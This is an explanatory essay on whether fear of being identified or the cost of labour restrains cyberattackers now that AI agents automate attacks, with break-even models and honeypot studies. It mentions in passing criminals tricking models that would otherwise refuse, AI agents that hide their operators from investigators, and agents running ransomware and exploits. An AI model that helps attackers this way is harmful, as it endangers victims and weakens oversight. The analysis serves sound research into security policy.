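# Do attention and the risk of being identified still deter attackers once AI does the work?

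## What deterrence, attribution and the labour barrier mean

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into a computer system, steal what it holds or stop it working. Criminals carry out most attacks for money. States attack to spy or sabotage, and some people attack for a cause or for attention. Criminologists and economists of computer security have tried to explain why many people who could attack don't. Criminologists study deterrence, which means refraining from an act for fear of its consequences. The economists treat an attack as a business that has to cover its costs, and for a long time the main cost was skilled people's time. While every serious attack needed someone willing to take the risk and someone able to do the work, it was hard to say which was scarce. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human direction, now do part of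 the work.

### Many weak targets, few serious attacks

Serious attacks are rarer than most organisations' weak defences would suggest. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that only 24% of British businesses had controls in all five areas of Cyber Essentials, the government's scheme of basic protections, and 47% used two-factor login. Yet only 1% reported a ransomware attack, in which intruders lock or steal data and demand payment, and some 3% had suffered any cyber crime other than phishing, the sending of deceptive messages to extract passwords or money. Across all businesses, that is about a million lacking controls in at least one of the five areas and some 43,000 victims of non-phishing cyber crime.

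Organisations are also slow to fix known security flaws. They fully fixed only 26% of those the US government lists as already exploited by attackers, and the median fix took 43 days, according to Information Security Buzz's report on Verizon's 2026 breach study. Even so, the insurer Coalition, which has more than 100,000 policyholders, had a claims rate of only 1.54% in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026).

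These counts are rough. DSIT's survey covers only incidents that businesses spotted and were willing to report, and its fieldwork ended in December 2025, before a sharp rise in ransomware. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 attacks claimed by gangs worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, a record and 61% more than a year earlier. Victims had confirmed only 247 of them. One per cent of British businesses is about 14,000 firms, so either the gangs' lists miss many small cases or the survey includes attempts that failed. But even if the true number of attacks were several times higher, most weak targets would still not have been attacked.

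Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) offers an economic explanation for why most internet users come to no harm, even though a defence is supposedly only as good as its weakest link. It argues that a large-scale attack has to be profitable on average. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts are worth. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* similarly argues that an attack that needs effort for each victim makes sense only against the few who are worth much more than average, so most people never face one.

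Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, apply the same reasoning to companies. They argue that there are many trained attackers but far fewer than there are vulnerable firms, partly because lawful software jobs pay well for the same skills. The labour barrier is the skilled and routine human work an attack needs, which limits how many people can attack and how often. Murphy and Stone argue that the threat of prosecution also deters attacks that would have been profitable.

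AI helps to tell the two explanations apart because it should lower the labour barrier more than it reduces the fear of being identified. If labour was the limit, attacks should multiply as agents take over the work, and many of the new attackers should be people who could not have managed before. If fear was the limit, high-capability actors (the individuals, gangs and state teams already able to carry out serious attacks without AI) should keep avoiding the victims they avoided out of caution, even though AI lets them attack more often. However, Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove many of the human traces that investigators rely on. AI would then weaken both fear and the labour barrier, and a rise in attacks would fit either explanation.

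### Kinds of deterrence

Suppose someone runs a booter, a website that sells attacks that flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. If the owner closes it after reading that police arrested a rival, that is general deterrence, because someone else's punishment prompted the decision. If the owner closes it after serving a sentence, that is specific deterrence. If the owner stops because he is in prison and cannot use a computer, that is incapacitation. All three may contribute to a fall in attacks after a wave of arrests, and their effects cannot be separated using arrest figures alone.

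Most of the caution that attackers show stops short of quitting. In 1975 the criminologist Jack Gibbs distinguished absolute deterrence, in which people abstain from crime altogether to avoid punishment, from restrictive deterrence, in which they keep offending but do so less often, less seriously or more cautiously to lower the chance of capture. *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) traces how later researchers refined the idea of restrictive deterrence. Raymond Paternoster pointed out in 1989 that it can only appear among people who have already decided to offend. Bruce Jacobs, who studied crack dealers in the 1990s, found two forms of it. Some dealers sold less to reduce their chances of arrest. Others kept selling but took precautions, such as refusing a familiar customer who suddenly wanted far more than usual.

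Hackers take similar precautions. Howell and colleagues compare commands that check who else is logged in to a burglar's look through the window. They also mention intruders who route their connection through a series of computers to hide its origin, and who erase the traces of a visit. Researchers test such behaviour by setting up computers for intruders to break into, called honeypots, and showing some of the intruders a warning.

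Restrictive deterrence is easy to miss in statistics. If a gang responds to risk by no longer attacking hospitals and attacks twice as many accountancy firms instead, the total number of attacks rises even though the gang was deterred from attacking hospitals. Criminologists call it displacement when crime moves to another place, target or method instead of ending. Whether displacement counts as a success depends on how much more harm attacks on the abandoned targets would have done.

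### Certainty, severity and what attackers believe

Criminology's standard finding is that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, narrows this to the certainty of being caught. In California, people whose next serious conviction would bring 25 years or more in prison had arrest rates only about 20% lower than a comparable group. In Florida, offending barely changed at 18, when people become subject to adult courts and their heavier sentences. Yet in a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the near-certain prospect of even a short spell in jail made people pay. None of these studies concerns computer crime, and failing to pay a fine is very different from extortion, so it is only a reasonable presumption that the finding applies to hackers.

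Nagin also explains why certainty is hard to raise. It is a product of several probabilities, one for each stage of the justice system. For a cyberattack the chain needs an extra link at the start:

P(punished) = P(identified) × P(arrested, if identified) × P(convicted, if arrested)

Suppose investigators identify three attackers in ten, police arrest one in twenty of those, and courts convict nine in ten of the people arrested. The chance of punishment is 1.35%. Doubling every sentence would not change that, but doubling the share of identified attackers whom police arrest would double it. An arrest can also make someone lose friends, family standing and a career, whatever the court later decides, and Nagin thinks these informal consequences may be far worse than the legal ones.

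A long prison sentence may still deter attackers who face a real chance of receiving it. Paternoster and Iovanni discuss a hypothesis by Harold Grasmick and George Bryjak that severe penalties deter only when punishment is certain enough to make the threat credible. If that is right, heavier penalties for hacking do little to deter attackers in countries that will never extradite them.

Deterrence depends on what attackers believe about their risk, because they cannot look up the true probability of arrest. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reads the literature as evidence that people's own estimates of risk often, though not always, shape how frequently they break rules. He ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its size last. However, one study in Nagin's review found that young men raised their estimate of the risk of jail on reaching adulthood, by 5.2 percentage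 points for car theft, with no convincing change in their behaviour. Hackers may start from a low estimate. Howell and colleagues cite research that found the hacking community ignorant of the relevant laws, and other work suggesting that hackers know how poorly the authorities police them. An attack's break-even probability is the perceived chance of identification and punishment above which the attack stops being worthwhile, and it varies with what the attacker stands to gain and lose.

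### The steps of an attack, and who did the work

A ransomware attack has five steps, and until recently each of them required people. The attacker first chooses a target by finding organisations with a weakness and judging which of them can pay.

The attacker must next get in. One way is to discover a previously unknown flaw and write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that a team may spend months without finding a suitable bug, or find one that cannot support a reliable attack. Murphy and Stone cite an estimate that turning a known vulnerability into a working exploit takes about three weeks. So attackers instead buy stolen passwords, recruit insiders or trick employees, which also takes labour, though of a less specialised kind.

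Once inside, the intruder has to move from the first computer to the ones that matter. Every company's network is different, and Murphy and Stone argue that before advanced AI, attackers could automate hardly any of this movement and be confident it would succeed. The exception is worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine through one shared flaw.

Extortion is closer to office work, because someone must pick out the data whose release would hurt the victim, set a price, negotiate and follow up. The average demand in Comparitech's count for the third quarter of 2026 was $602,400. A gang named The Gentlemen took a ransom from the South African firm MIP Holdings to delete stolen data, then began listing MIP's clients on its leak site to extort them too.

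The last step is cashing out, turning a payment into money the attacker can spend without being identified. The WannaCry worm of 2017 infected hundreds of thousands of computers and did more than $4 billion of damage, yet victims sent the attackers only about $250,000. Nobody is sure what the attackers wanted, so the case is poor evidence about profit, but it does show that infecting machines is a separate job from collecting money and is worth little without it.

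JadePuffer, a 2026 ransomware attack that researchers believe was the first run entirely by an AI agent, had a similar weakness. The agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), but it failed to encrypt the victim's data and may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom.

Long before AI agents, criminals got round the labour barrier by paying others to do the work. Europol's *Organised Crime Online* (2025) describes a "crime-as-a-service economy" in which forums on the dark web sell stolen data. Allodi (2018) infiltrated a prominent Russian market where members traded attack technology and a full range of attack services. Booter customers need no technical knowledge, though ransomware affiliates, who break into victims' systems using a gang's extortion software and share the proceeds, need some. CTech reports that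 one kind of phishing by a single subscription service rose 1,380% in early 2026 compared with the second half of 2025, and attributes such growth to automated kits and AI-written content.

An attacker who buys labour risks being identified, because any supplier, partner or market administrator may inform on them or may have a server seized that holds the attacker's name. An AI agent that supplies the skill also removes the need for an accomplice. If the agent runs on a company's servers, the company may keep a record of the requests, but a model running on the attacker's own machine leaves no such record with anyone else.

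One serious objection to putting so much weight on labour comes from Saxe's *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, which argues that most attackers already reach their goals with simple phishing, stolen passwords and old flaws, so a new ability to find vulnerabilities gives them little. Saxe also notes that chatbots and voice cloning have produced less fraud than many people predicted. The objection weakens forecasts of a sudden explosion in attacks. It is less damaging to the broader claim that labour limits attackers, because those who can already break in may still lack the time for the rest of the job.

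### Kinds of attacker and what they can lose

Novices gather on hacking forums, where they swap tools and boast. Older hackers derided them as "script kiddies", people who run programs they do not understand. Novices have a lot to lose relative to what they gain, because a first arrest can damage an education or a career that has hardly begun. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, adds professional ethics to fear and labour as a restraint on attackers. Long training usually instils a professional code, so people who acquire the ability without the training may also lack the scruples, and on that view AI enlarges the group with the fewest inhibitions.

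Professional gangs have more to protect. Qilin and The Gentlemen, the two busiest in the third quarter of 2026, claimed 357 and 342 attacks. A gang has income, servers, a reputation for keeping its word to victims who pay, and affiliates who will leave if it looks unsafe. Many gangs also depend on a country that does not prosecute or extradite attackers who leave its own interests alone. Losing that protection could hurt a gang's leaders more than any single indictment abroad.

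State teams work under orders. Their members face little danger at home, but a foreign warrant can make travel risky. Italian police arrested an alleged Chinese hacker, wanted in the United States, while he was visiting Italy. A spying operation mostly risks losing its access. In 2017, attackers whom Murphy and Stone identify as Chinese state actors stole records on about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. They had 76 days inside its systems before the company noticed.

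For people who attack to make a political point or a name for themselves, attention is the reward. They want the public to see the attack and credit it to their pseudonym, and they lose only if someone identifies the person behind the pseudonym.

### Identification, prosecution and attention

An attacker may fear being identified, which depends on attribution. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, by technical, legal or political means, and analysts can be more or less confident in the result. They look for clues that come from people, such as reused code, habits in exploit design, working hours and who benefits from the attack.

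Prosecuting an identified attacker takes a government that is able and willing to act. The US Justice Department filed a criminal complaint in 2018 against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean, over attacks that included WannaCry. The complaint sets out the evidence in detail, but the US cannot arrest him while he stays in North Korea. Most police forces also will not pursue offences whose victims live overseas, according to CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime*. But police who seize a booter's customer database may prosecute someone whose attacks nobody had thought worth reporting.

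Attention risk, which forum users call "heat", is the danger that a conspicuous attack draws police, governments or rivals to the attacker. It can hurt even attackers who will never face trial. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in the United States in 2021, the Russian government was reportedly displeased with the gang allegedly responsible, and the gang said it had not meant to cause fuel shortages.

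Murphy and Stone conclude from that case that attackers who want to stay below the level of damage that would anger a government cannot reliably predict how much damage they will cause. An AI agent that conceals its operator makes identification less likely, but it does not make the damage smaller or less visible. An operator who does not understand the network under attack is also less able to predict the damage.

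## Three answers and the calculation that separates them

Researchers give three answers to why capable attackers hold back and whether they will continue to. On the fear view, the prospect of arrest or unwelcome attention restrains people who could already do serious damage, so cheap AI labour changes little for them. On the erosion view, fear did restrain them, but automation is now weakening that restraint. On the cost view, fear was never the main restraint, because most attacks were too expensive, too badly paid or too dull to be worth anyone's time.

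The disagreement is about what an attack earns, what its labour costs, how likely punishment is and how much the attacker would lose if punished. A short calculation that includes all four gives different predictions for different attackers as the labour cost falls towards zero.

### The fear view

On the fear view, a gang that has already extorted money from hundreds of firms does not need an AI agent to teach it how to extort money from a water company. The victims that gangs might prefer to avoid are not always harder to break into, either. According to a 2026 commentary from CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, smaller companies and public bodies lack the money for adequate security. The commentary cites recent attacks on water facilities in Michigan, which also show that some attackers do target such places. But if high-capability actors attack them less often than their weakness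 would suggest, a shortage of labour can't be the reason.

The next premise is that these attackers avoid the things that would bring the police. Some of the evidence comes from the rules that criminals impose on each other. For *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues (2020) interviewed people who run booters and read the archives of underground forums. One booter operator forbade customers to attack schools' websites. A forum member defended a ban on discussing payment fraud by arguing that the police would otherwise seize the site and arrest its owner. The researchers think operators make such rules partly to avoid police attention and partly because they believe in them. This is a problem for the fear view, because an operator could ban attacks on schools out of either decency or caution.

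Finally, AI does not change who goes to prison. Courts don't try AI agents, so the police look for the person who set the agent to work, and that person still has to collect the money, spend it and live somewhere. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, described the risks of automated theft long before AI agents existed. They contrasted serial thieves, who use one software flaw to rob victims one after another, with parallel thieves, who automate the theft and attack many victims at once. A parallel thief can't tailor the theft to each victim, so the program makes the same assumptions about every target, and a wrong one may lead to the thief's conviction. A flood of break-ins is also harder to hide than a few careful ones, and each ransom collected is another transaction in which the thief may make a mistake. An AI agent can adapt to each network, which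 removes much of the risk from wrong assumptions, but it doesn't make a flood of break-ins or ransom payments any less conspicuous.

Some researchers also doubt that AI adds much for the groups whose restraint matters most. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) distinguishes efficiency (doing the same work faster and with fewer people) from effectiveness (reliably getting in, staying hidden and achieving the aim). He argues that AI mainly makes weak attackers more efficient and does little to make strong ones more effective, because advanced operations depend on deception and current models are poor at it. This is the weakest support for the fear view, because most of the evidence behind the theory dates from early 2025 or before, and CEPA's commentary describes newer tools, such as Anthropic's Mythos model, as finding flaws and writing the code to exploit them.

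The harder problem for the fear view is that many capable attackers have little reason to fear a court. CEPA's commentary argues that the penalties for hacking from sanctuaries such as Russia have been negligible for decades, so attackers there have little incentive to stop. A defender of the fear view can reply that gang leaders in a safe haven fear their own government's displeasure, as the Colonial pipeline case suggests. But that reply covers only attacks conspicuous enough to embarrass the host government, not the thousands of smaller ones.

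### The erosion view

Murphy and Stone make the fullest case that deterrence will erode. They focus on "trailing-edge organisations", their term for firms that run old software, understaff their security teams and install fixes late. They argue that these firms have survived because attackers had not got round to them.

They agree with the fear view that the threat of prosecution held attackers back before AI. Investigators could identify many culprits with high confidence. Extradition treaties and the reach of the US Justice Department meant that living abroad did not guarantee safety. Governments, wanting to avoid diplomatic trouble, also pressured their own hackers. But the argument for erosion is that AI removes the conditions that made this deterrence work.

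First, an attacker can hand the operation to an agent while it is under way, which matters most when many targets become available at once, such as when someone posts a large batch of stolen passwords. While building CVE-Bench, which tests whether AI can exploit published flaws, one of the two authors saw how little help a person now needs. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model that is now old, he exploited several serious flaws within hours, using only their published descriptions and the software's public change history.

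Making attacks easier to run also brings in new attackers. An attacker used to need at least a foundation in computer science, which took a degree or a lot of study. A model can now guide a beginner through setting up servers and scouting a target, and Murphy and Stone expect that humans may soon only need to name targets and goals.

The traces that identify attackers also disappear. An agent can write new code, work at any hour and reveal nothing about an operator it has no information about. Once amateurs can mount serious attacks, asking which government stood to benefit also narrows the list of suspects much less. Murphy and Stone conclude that weaker attribution will probably lead directly to more people being willing to risk an attack.

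Murphy and Stone acknowledge that their argument requires AI to keep improving and criminals to get hold of a model that will comply, or trick one that would otherwise refuse. They also expect investigators to develop new methods in time, and defenders eventually to gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders on their own networks, because defenders can watch everything that happens there. Firms that lag in adopting technology will be slow to benefit, because each has its own tangle of systems, and fitting new tools to it takes money and staff. Murphy and Stone's version of the erosion view is therefore a forecast of a dangerous period of unknown length.

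In a footnote, Murphy and Stone consider what they call a straightforward counterargument, that attackers deliberately avoid doing so much damage that governments would have to respond. If that is why serious attacks are rare, cheap labour will not lead to many more. They reply that more people will try once attacks are cheaper, which makes collective restraint much harder to coordinate. They also conclude from the Colonial pipeline attack that attackers can't predict how much damage they will do.

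The reply about coordination is only partly right. If one gang's attack on a pipeline brings a crackdown on every gang, then restraint is a shared good, each gang is tempted to leave it to the others, and many newcomers will undermine it. But much of the official response to an attack falls on whoever did it. A gang that spares hospitals because the police would hunt it down has no need to coordinate with anyone, and will keep sparing them however many amateurs appear. Uncertainty about damage can also either weaken or strengthen restraint. An attacker who can't tell a contained attack from a national emergency will sometimes cause the emergency by mistake, but a cautious one has a reason to stay further away.

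Another argument for the erosion view does not depend on hiding. Suppose the police can bring 50 cases a year against 10,000 attackers, so each attacker faces a 0.5% chance of prosecution. If cheap agents double the number of attackers and the police budget stays the same, the chance falls to 0.25%, even though attackers are no harder to identify.

### The cost view

The cost view holds that ordinary economics explains what people credit to fear. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) starts by comparing the numbers of attackers and users. When the internet had two billion users, even two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers, would have meant only one attacker for every thousand users. So most people can't be facing a determined attacker, whatever the state of their defences.

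Herley then sets out when an attack is profitable on average. The average includes failed attacks, and the cost includes finding a suitable victim beforehand and turning the access into money afterwards. He calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort", though many people treat these costs as too small to matter. If attacks cost nothing, he argues, criminals would attack every target continuously and spam would drown all other traffic.

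Some attacks avoid this limit because their cost hardly grows with the number of victims. Herley calls these attacks, such as phishing, scalable. But an attack that reaches millions alerts defenders and rival criminals who want to copy it. Most types of attack are non-scalable, meaning they need work on each victim. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that the attacker must be able to tell which few victims are worth that work.

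Profitable victims are hard to identify. Suppose that one user in 10,000 would be profitable and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to cover costs. The attacker must then find an observable feature that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Herley compares this with mammograms. After decades of research, a positive result is about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

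By Herley's arithmetic, if an agent cuts the cost of each attempt to a fortieth, the attacker needs one success in 800 attempts instead of one in 20, and the feature has to be only 12.5 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Mammograms already distinguish people with breast cancer from people without it slightly better than that. On the cost view, AI should therefore have a large effect, provided that finding and attacking victims was the expensive part.

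Herley thought that cashing out was expensive too. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they notice them, so thieves need "money mules", people who accept the stolen money and send it on in a form nobody can reverse. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers. The supply of mules therefore limited theft from bank accounts, and stolen passwords sold for a tiny fraction of the balances behind them. One network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. This part of the argument is now dated. Herley was writing mostly about individuals' bank and email accounts and gave ransomware a single sentence. Ransomware gangs now demand $602,400 on average from organisations, by Comparitech's count, and this makes far more money even if many victims refuse.

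Writing an exploit takes the same work however many people it is used against. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue that when this work is large, mass attackers will use only one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are simple to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Data from two million attack signatures, the patterns that security software uses to recognise attacks, supported these predictions. Fear of the police alone would give attackers no particular reason to behave this way.

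If the fixed cost of developing an exploit falls far enough, obscure software becomes worth attacking. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, summarises a simple model that Carlini and colleagues published in May 2025. In the model, an exploit's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the code. If a hypothetical program has 50 business users, each worth $2,000 to a thief, an exploit that costs $150,000 to develop loses $50,000, while one that costs $1,000 earns $99,000.

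Tedium can drive people out of cybercrime, though it doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. The booter operators in the study by Collier and colleagues spent their time renting servers, replacing the ones that hosting companies shut down, scanning the internet for machines to misuse and dealing with complaints. Forum moderators who got paid often earned around $20 a month. One operator described losing all motivation after almost a year. A member of a chat channel had deleted their own botnet, a network of hijacked devices, out of boredom. The researchers also judged that booter customers generally believe, correctly, that they are too petty to interest the police. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a post on the research group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, concludes that people leave cybercrime because of burnout far more often than because of the justice system.

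That conclusion rests on forum data and eleven interviews with people who ran booters, a low-level part of cybercrime. Someone who quit because a rival was arrested might also prefer to say he was bored. Boredom and policing are also harder to separate than the cost view suggests. Collier and colleagues point out that each takedown makes the operators repeat the same tedious setup work, and they recommend this as a way to drive people out. An AI agent that rebuilt the servers overnight would make that method ineffective, even if it did nothing to hide the operator.

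### The break-even probability

The calculation starts from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of a 1968 economics article. In Becker's account, a person commits an offence when it is worth more to him, on average, than any other use of his time and resources. Becker expresses punishment as a sum of money. The cost of a prison term is the earnings the prisoner loses plus the value he puts on his lost freedom, so the same sentence costs more to someone with good prospects.

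Let g be the average gain from an attack, with failures counted as zero. Let c be the cost of its labour, including any lawful wages the attacker gives up. S is the punishment expressed in money, and p is the chance that the attack leads to punishment. A first attack pays if

g − c > pS

Dividing both sides by S gives the break-even probability:

p\* = (g − c) / S

An attacker goes ahead only if they believe p is lower than p\*. If c is larger than g, p\* is negative, and the attack loses money even if the police never catch anyone. In effect, the cost view is that c used to be larger than g for most possible attacks.

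The smaller of two invented attackers expects to gain $3,000 from an attack and would lose $500,000, mostly in future earnings, if convicted. Doing the work by hand takes $2,000 of labour, so the attack breaks even at a 0.2% chance of conviction. An AI agent cuts the labour to $50, which raises the break-even chance to 0.59%. If the real chance is 0.5%, the attack had an expected loss before and now has an expected profit.

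The other is a capable gang that expects $1 million from a conspicuous victim and would lose $10 million, through prison and the end of its business, if punished. Labour costs it $100,000, so it breaks even at a 9% chance of punishment. Free labour raises that only to 10%. If attacking this victim carries a 30% chance of punishment, the gang should leave it alone with or without AI.

Suppose the same gang also considers a victim whose troubles would never make the news. It would gain only $300,000 for the same labour, and the chance of punishment is 2.5%. The break-even probability is 2% if the gang does the work by hand and 3% if labour is free, so in this case free labour changes the gang's decision from not attacking to attacking.

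| Attacker and method | Gain g | Labour c | Punishment S | Break-even p\* | Assumed p | Average result of one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attacker, by hand | $3,000 | $2,000 | $500,000 | 0.2% | 0.5% | −$1,500 |
| Small attacker, with AI | $3,000 | $50 | $500,000 | 0.59% | 0.5% | +$450 |
| Gang, conspicuous victim, by hand | $1m | $100,000 | $10m | 9% | 30% | −$2.1m |
| Gang, conspicuous victim, with AI | $1m | $0 | $10m | 10% | 30% | −$2m |
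| Gang, quiet victim, by hand | $300,000 | $100,000 | $10m | 2% | 2.5% | −$50,000 |
| Gang, quiet victim, with AI | $300,000 | $0 | $10m | 3% | 2.5% | +$50,000 |

Cheaper labour changes a decision only when the actual p lies between the old break-even probability and the new one. The width of that gap is the saving in labour divided by S, so a larger S makes it narrower. A single figure for the total number of attacks therefore can't show which of the three views is right. AI could bring in many small attackers and lead gangs to attack many more quiet firms, while gangs remain as cautious as before about conspicuous ones.

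For the erosion view to hold for a capable gang considering a conspicuous victim, AI would have to cut the chance of punishment from 30% to below 10%, a reduction of more than two thirds. Free labour would barely affect the gang's decision, which depends almost entirely on whether automation hides the people behind the attack.

Blocking attacks can also make them unprofitable, but cheap labour weakens this approach as it does punishment. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) shows that, without punishment, attacks stop paying once the defender's chance of blocking them exceeds 1 − c/b, where c is the attacker's cost and b is the gain from a success. If the small attacker's $3,000 is the gain from a success, blocking more than one attack in three is enough to discourage him when labour costs $2,000. At $50, the defence has to block more than 98%. *Defensive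 Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models the race to find flaws. In that model, the attacker gives up searching once the defenders' rate of finding flaws multiplied by their rate of repairing them reaches a threshold inversely proportional to the attacker's cost. If searching becomes 40 times cheaper, the defenders' product must become 40 times larger. So where agents have made attacks cheap, defence has to be close to perfect, or something like fear must also deter attackers.

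### Many attacks, one punishment

Few criminals stop at one attack. If an attacker makes n attacks and can be punished only once for all of them, the average result is

n(g − c) − S[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance of getting away with every attack, so the expression in square brackets is the chance of punishment. Gains grow with each attack, but the punishment cannot exceed S.

At p = 0.5%, the small attacker working by hand has an average loss that grows to about $117,000 at around 180 attacks, then shrinks and becomes a profit only at about 450. If the $2,000 of labour per attack stands for 40 hours at $50 an hour, 450 attacks would take about nine years of full-time work, so the plan is impractical because of the labour, well before the risk of punishment rules it out. With AI, 100 attacks bring in $295,000 against an average punishment of $197,000, a profit of about $98,000,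 but the attacker also faces a 39% chance of prison.

The formula assumes that the attacker finishes all n attacks before the police arrive. The result changes if a prompt arrest ends the spree. Schechter and Smith worked this out for the serial thief, whose spree lasts until someone discovers and fixes the flaw he relies on. They found that the spree is worth the average profit from a single theft divided by the chance that each theft exposes the flaw. Dividing by a probability can make a profit larger but can't turn a loss into a profit, and the same holds when arrest ends the spree. The small attacker working by hand then never breaks even, however long he continues. With AI, a planned run of 100 attacks is worth about $35,000 instead of $98,000. The attacker gains the $63,000 difference by finishing before the police act, which agents working in parallel can do but one person at a keyboard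 can't.

Speed matters for the gang as well, and it makes the earlier conclusion less secure. At a 30% chance of punishment for each attack, the gang would break even with eleven simultaneous attacks on conspicuous victims if people did the work, or ten if labour were free. Its chance of escaping punishment would be 2% or 3%. It breaks even only because the calculation keeps S at $10 million however many victims there are. Courts usually punish eleven extortions more heavily than one, and governments hunt harder for the people responsible.

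### When attention raises the risk

So far p has been the same for every attack, but attention risk makes it rise with the number of attacks, the damage they do or the publicity they receive. Suppose the small attacker's 100 break-ins look enough alike for investigators to treat them as one campaign, and this doubles the chance of punishment for each one to 1%. The average profit of $98,000 then becomes an average loss of $22,000.

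The attacker's best response is to stop earlier. If each attack raises the risk of the next by 0.005 percentage points, starting from 0.5%, and an arrest ends the run, the attacker should stop after 18 attacks, because the nineteenth would bring p up to the break-even point of 0.59%. Labour used to limit how much such a person could do. Once labour is nearly free, attention sets the limit, and an attacker who could make thousands of attempts makes 18. On the fear view, restrictive deterrence should look roughly like this when AI agents do the work.

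Each attacker's p can also fall as attacks multiply, if everyone else's attacks keep the police busy. For someone who attacks for attention, publicity raises g along with p. He may choose the pipeline because the attack will be on the news, and the calculation favors quiet victims only if he cares more about avoiding prison than about fame.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that attackers are risk-neutral, meaning that they treat a 0.5% chance of losing $500,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $2,500. Most people would pay more than $2,500 to avoid that risk, which would lower their break-even probability. Criminals may instead prefer risk, in which case they would accept worse odds than the formula allows. Becker showed that if offenders respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, as criminologists generally find, then in his model they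 must prefer risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. Economists have since shown that this inference depends on how the model counts an offender's income, so it is weak evidence that hackers prefer risk.

The worked cases also let the attacker keep the proceeds after a conviction. That hardly matters for a single attack, since $3,000 is small beside $500,000, but it matters a great deal over a long run. If the police confiscate everything, the small attacker loses about $20,000 on average over 100 attacks with AI, instead of earning $98,000. His best plan is then to stop at about 30 attacks, for an average profit of only $6,000. Confiscation is therefore a much stronger threat to an attacker with many agents than to one working by hand, who has less to seize.

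The formula also assumes that the risk of each attack is independent of the others. Often one mistake, such as using a traceable payment account, exposes all the attacks at once. In the extreme case, 100 attacks carry no more risk than one, and even the small attacker working by hand would earn about $97,500 from them if he could find the time. Repetition is then safer than the formula suggests. But investigators also learn from each case. Schechter and Smith recommend that victims share what they find out, because a thief who expects this has more to fear from each additional target.

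The figures are invented, not estimated, and probably few attackers calculate anything. The calculation helps identify which facts matter to each view.

### Where the answers part

The most basic disagreement is over whether fear changes what attackers do at all. All three views accept that attackers say they worry about the police. Precautions that cost money, such as turning down a rich victim or paying for safer ways to move funds, would be stronger evidence that fear affects their behavior. The cost view can't easily explain why anyone would give up profit like that, though it can easily explain why people abandon a booter out of boredom.

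The answers also differ on whether enforcement is certain enough to matter. The 30% in the gang's case is a high estimate. The earlier example, which used invented probabilities, gave 1.35%, and at that rate the gang should attack the conspicuous victim with or without AI. The fear view holds for capable groups only if a conspicuous attack carries a far higher risk than an ordinary one, or if a gang can lose something of similar value, such as its safe haven, without a trial.

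Much therefore depends on whether publicity hurts attackers. If it draws police and angers host governments, it raises p, and cautious groups will avoid it. If a frightening reputation persuades the next victim to pay, it raises g, and the same groups may seek publicity. A gang can face both effects at different sizes.

Whether AI hides the attacker matters most to the erosion view. A modest loss of evidence could be enough to bring in small attackers, whose chance of punishment is already close to their break-even point. For the gang, it would take a collapse in the evidence. The fear view and the erosion view disagree about whether investigators can still identify attackers who use AI. Arrests of people who used agents would support the fear view, although those who escape will be missing from the record.

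Finally, attacks may still take a lot of human labour. Maschmeyer notes that the people who used AI models to steal data from the Mexican government in early 2026 wrote more than 1,000 separate prompts to guide them. If c has fallen only from $2,000 to $1,500, the small attacker's break-even probability rises from 0.2% to 0.3%, and at p = 0.5% he still stays out. A year without a surge in attacks would then not be evidence that fear deters attackers, because labour would still be a barrier.

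## Do attackers act as if they fear being caught?

Attackers often say they worry about the police, as the forum member who defended the ban on discussing payment fraud did, but they can say so without acting on it. Researchers can learn more about what attackers believe by watching them work. They have recorded thousands of intrusions into honeypots, shown some of the intruders a legal warning and compared how the two groups behaved afterward. Police forces have also bought advertisements that appear when people search for attack tools.

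### Precautions inside a stolen computer

In 2010 the University of Maryland ran honeypots that intruders could enter by guessing a password. *Empirical Studies Based on Honeypots for Characterizing Attackers Behavior* (Sobesto, 2015) estimated that 73 internet addresses belonged to 39 attackers, based on the intruders' typing rhythm and the software they installed. About 95% of the attackers checked who else was logged in, and almost 80% changed the account's password. Fewer than 60% hid what they had done. This surprised Sobesto, who had expected staying hidden to be one of attackers' main goals.

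These habits are weaker evidence of a fear of being caught than they seem. An intruder who checks for other users may be worried about the administrator or about another intruder, and a new password keeps both of them out. Rivals were a real possibility, because nine of the 60 honeypots that these people broke into had more than one attacker. Hiding also keeps a hacked computer available for longer, which is useful even to an intruder who isn't worried about prison.

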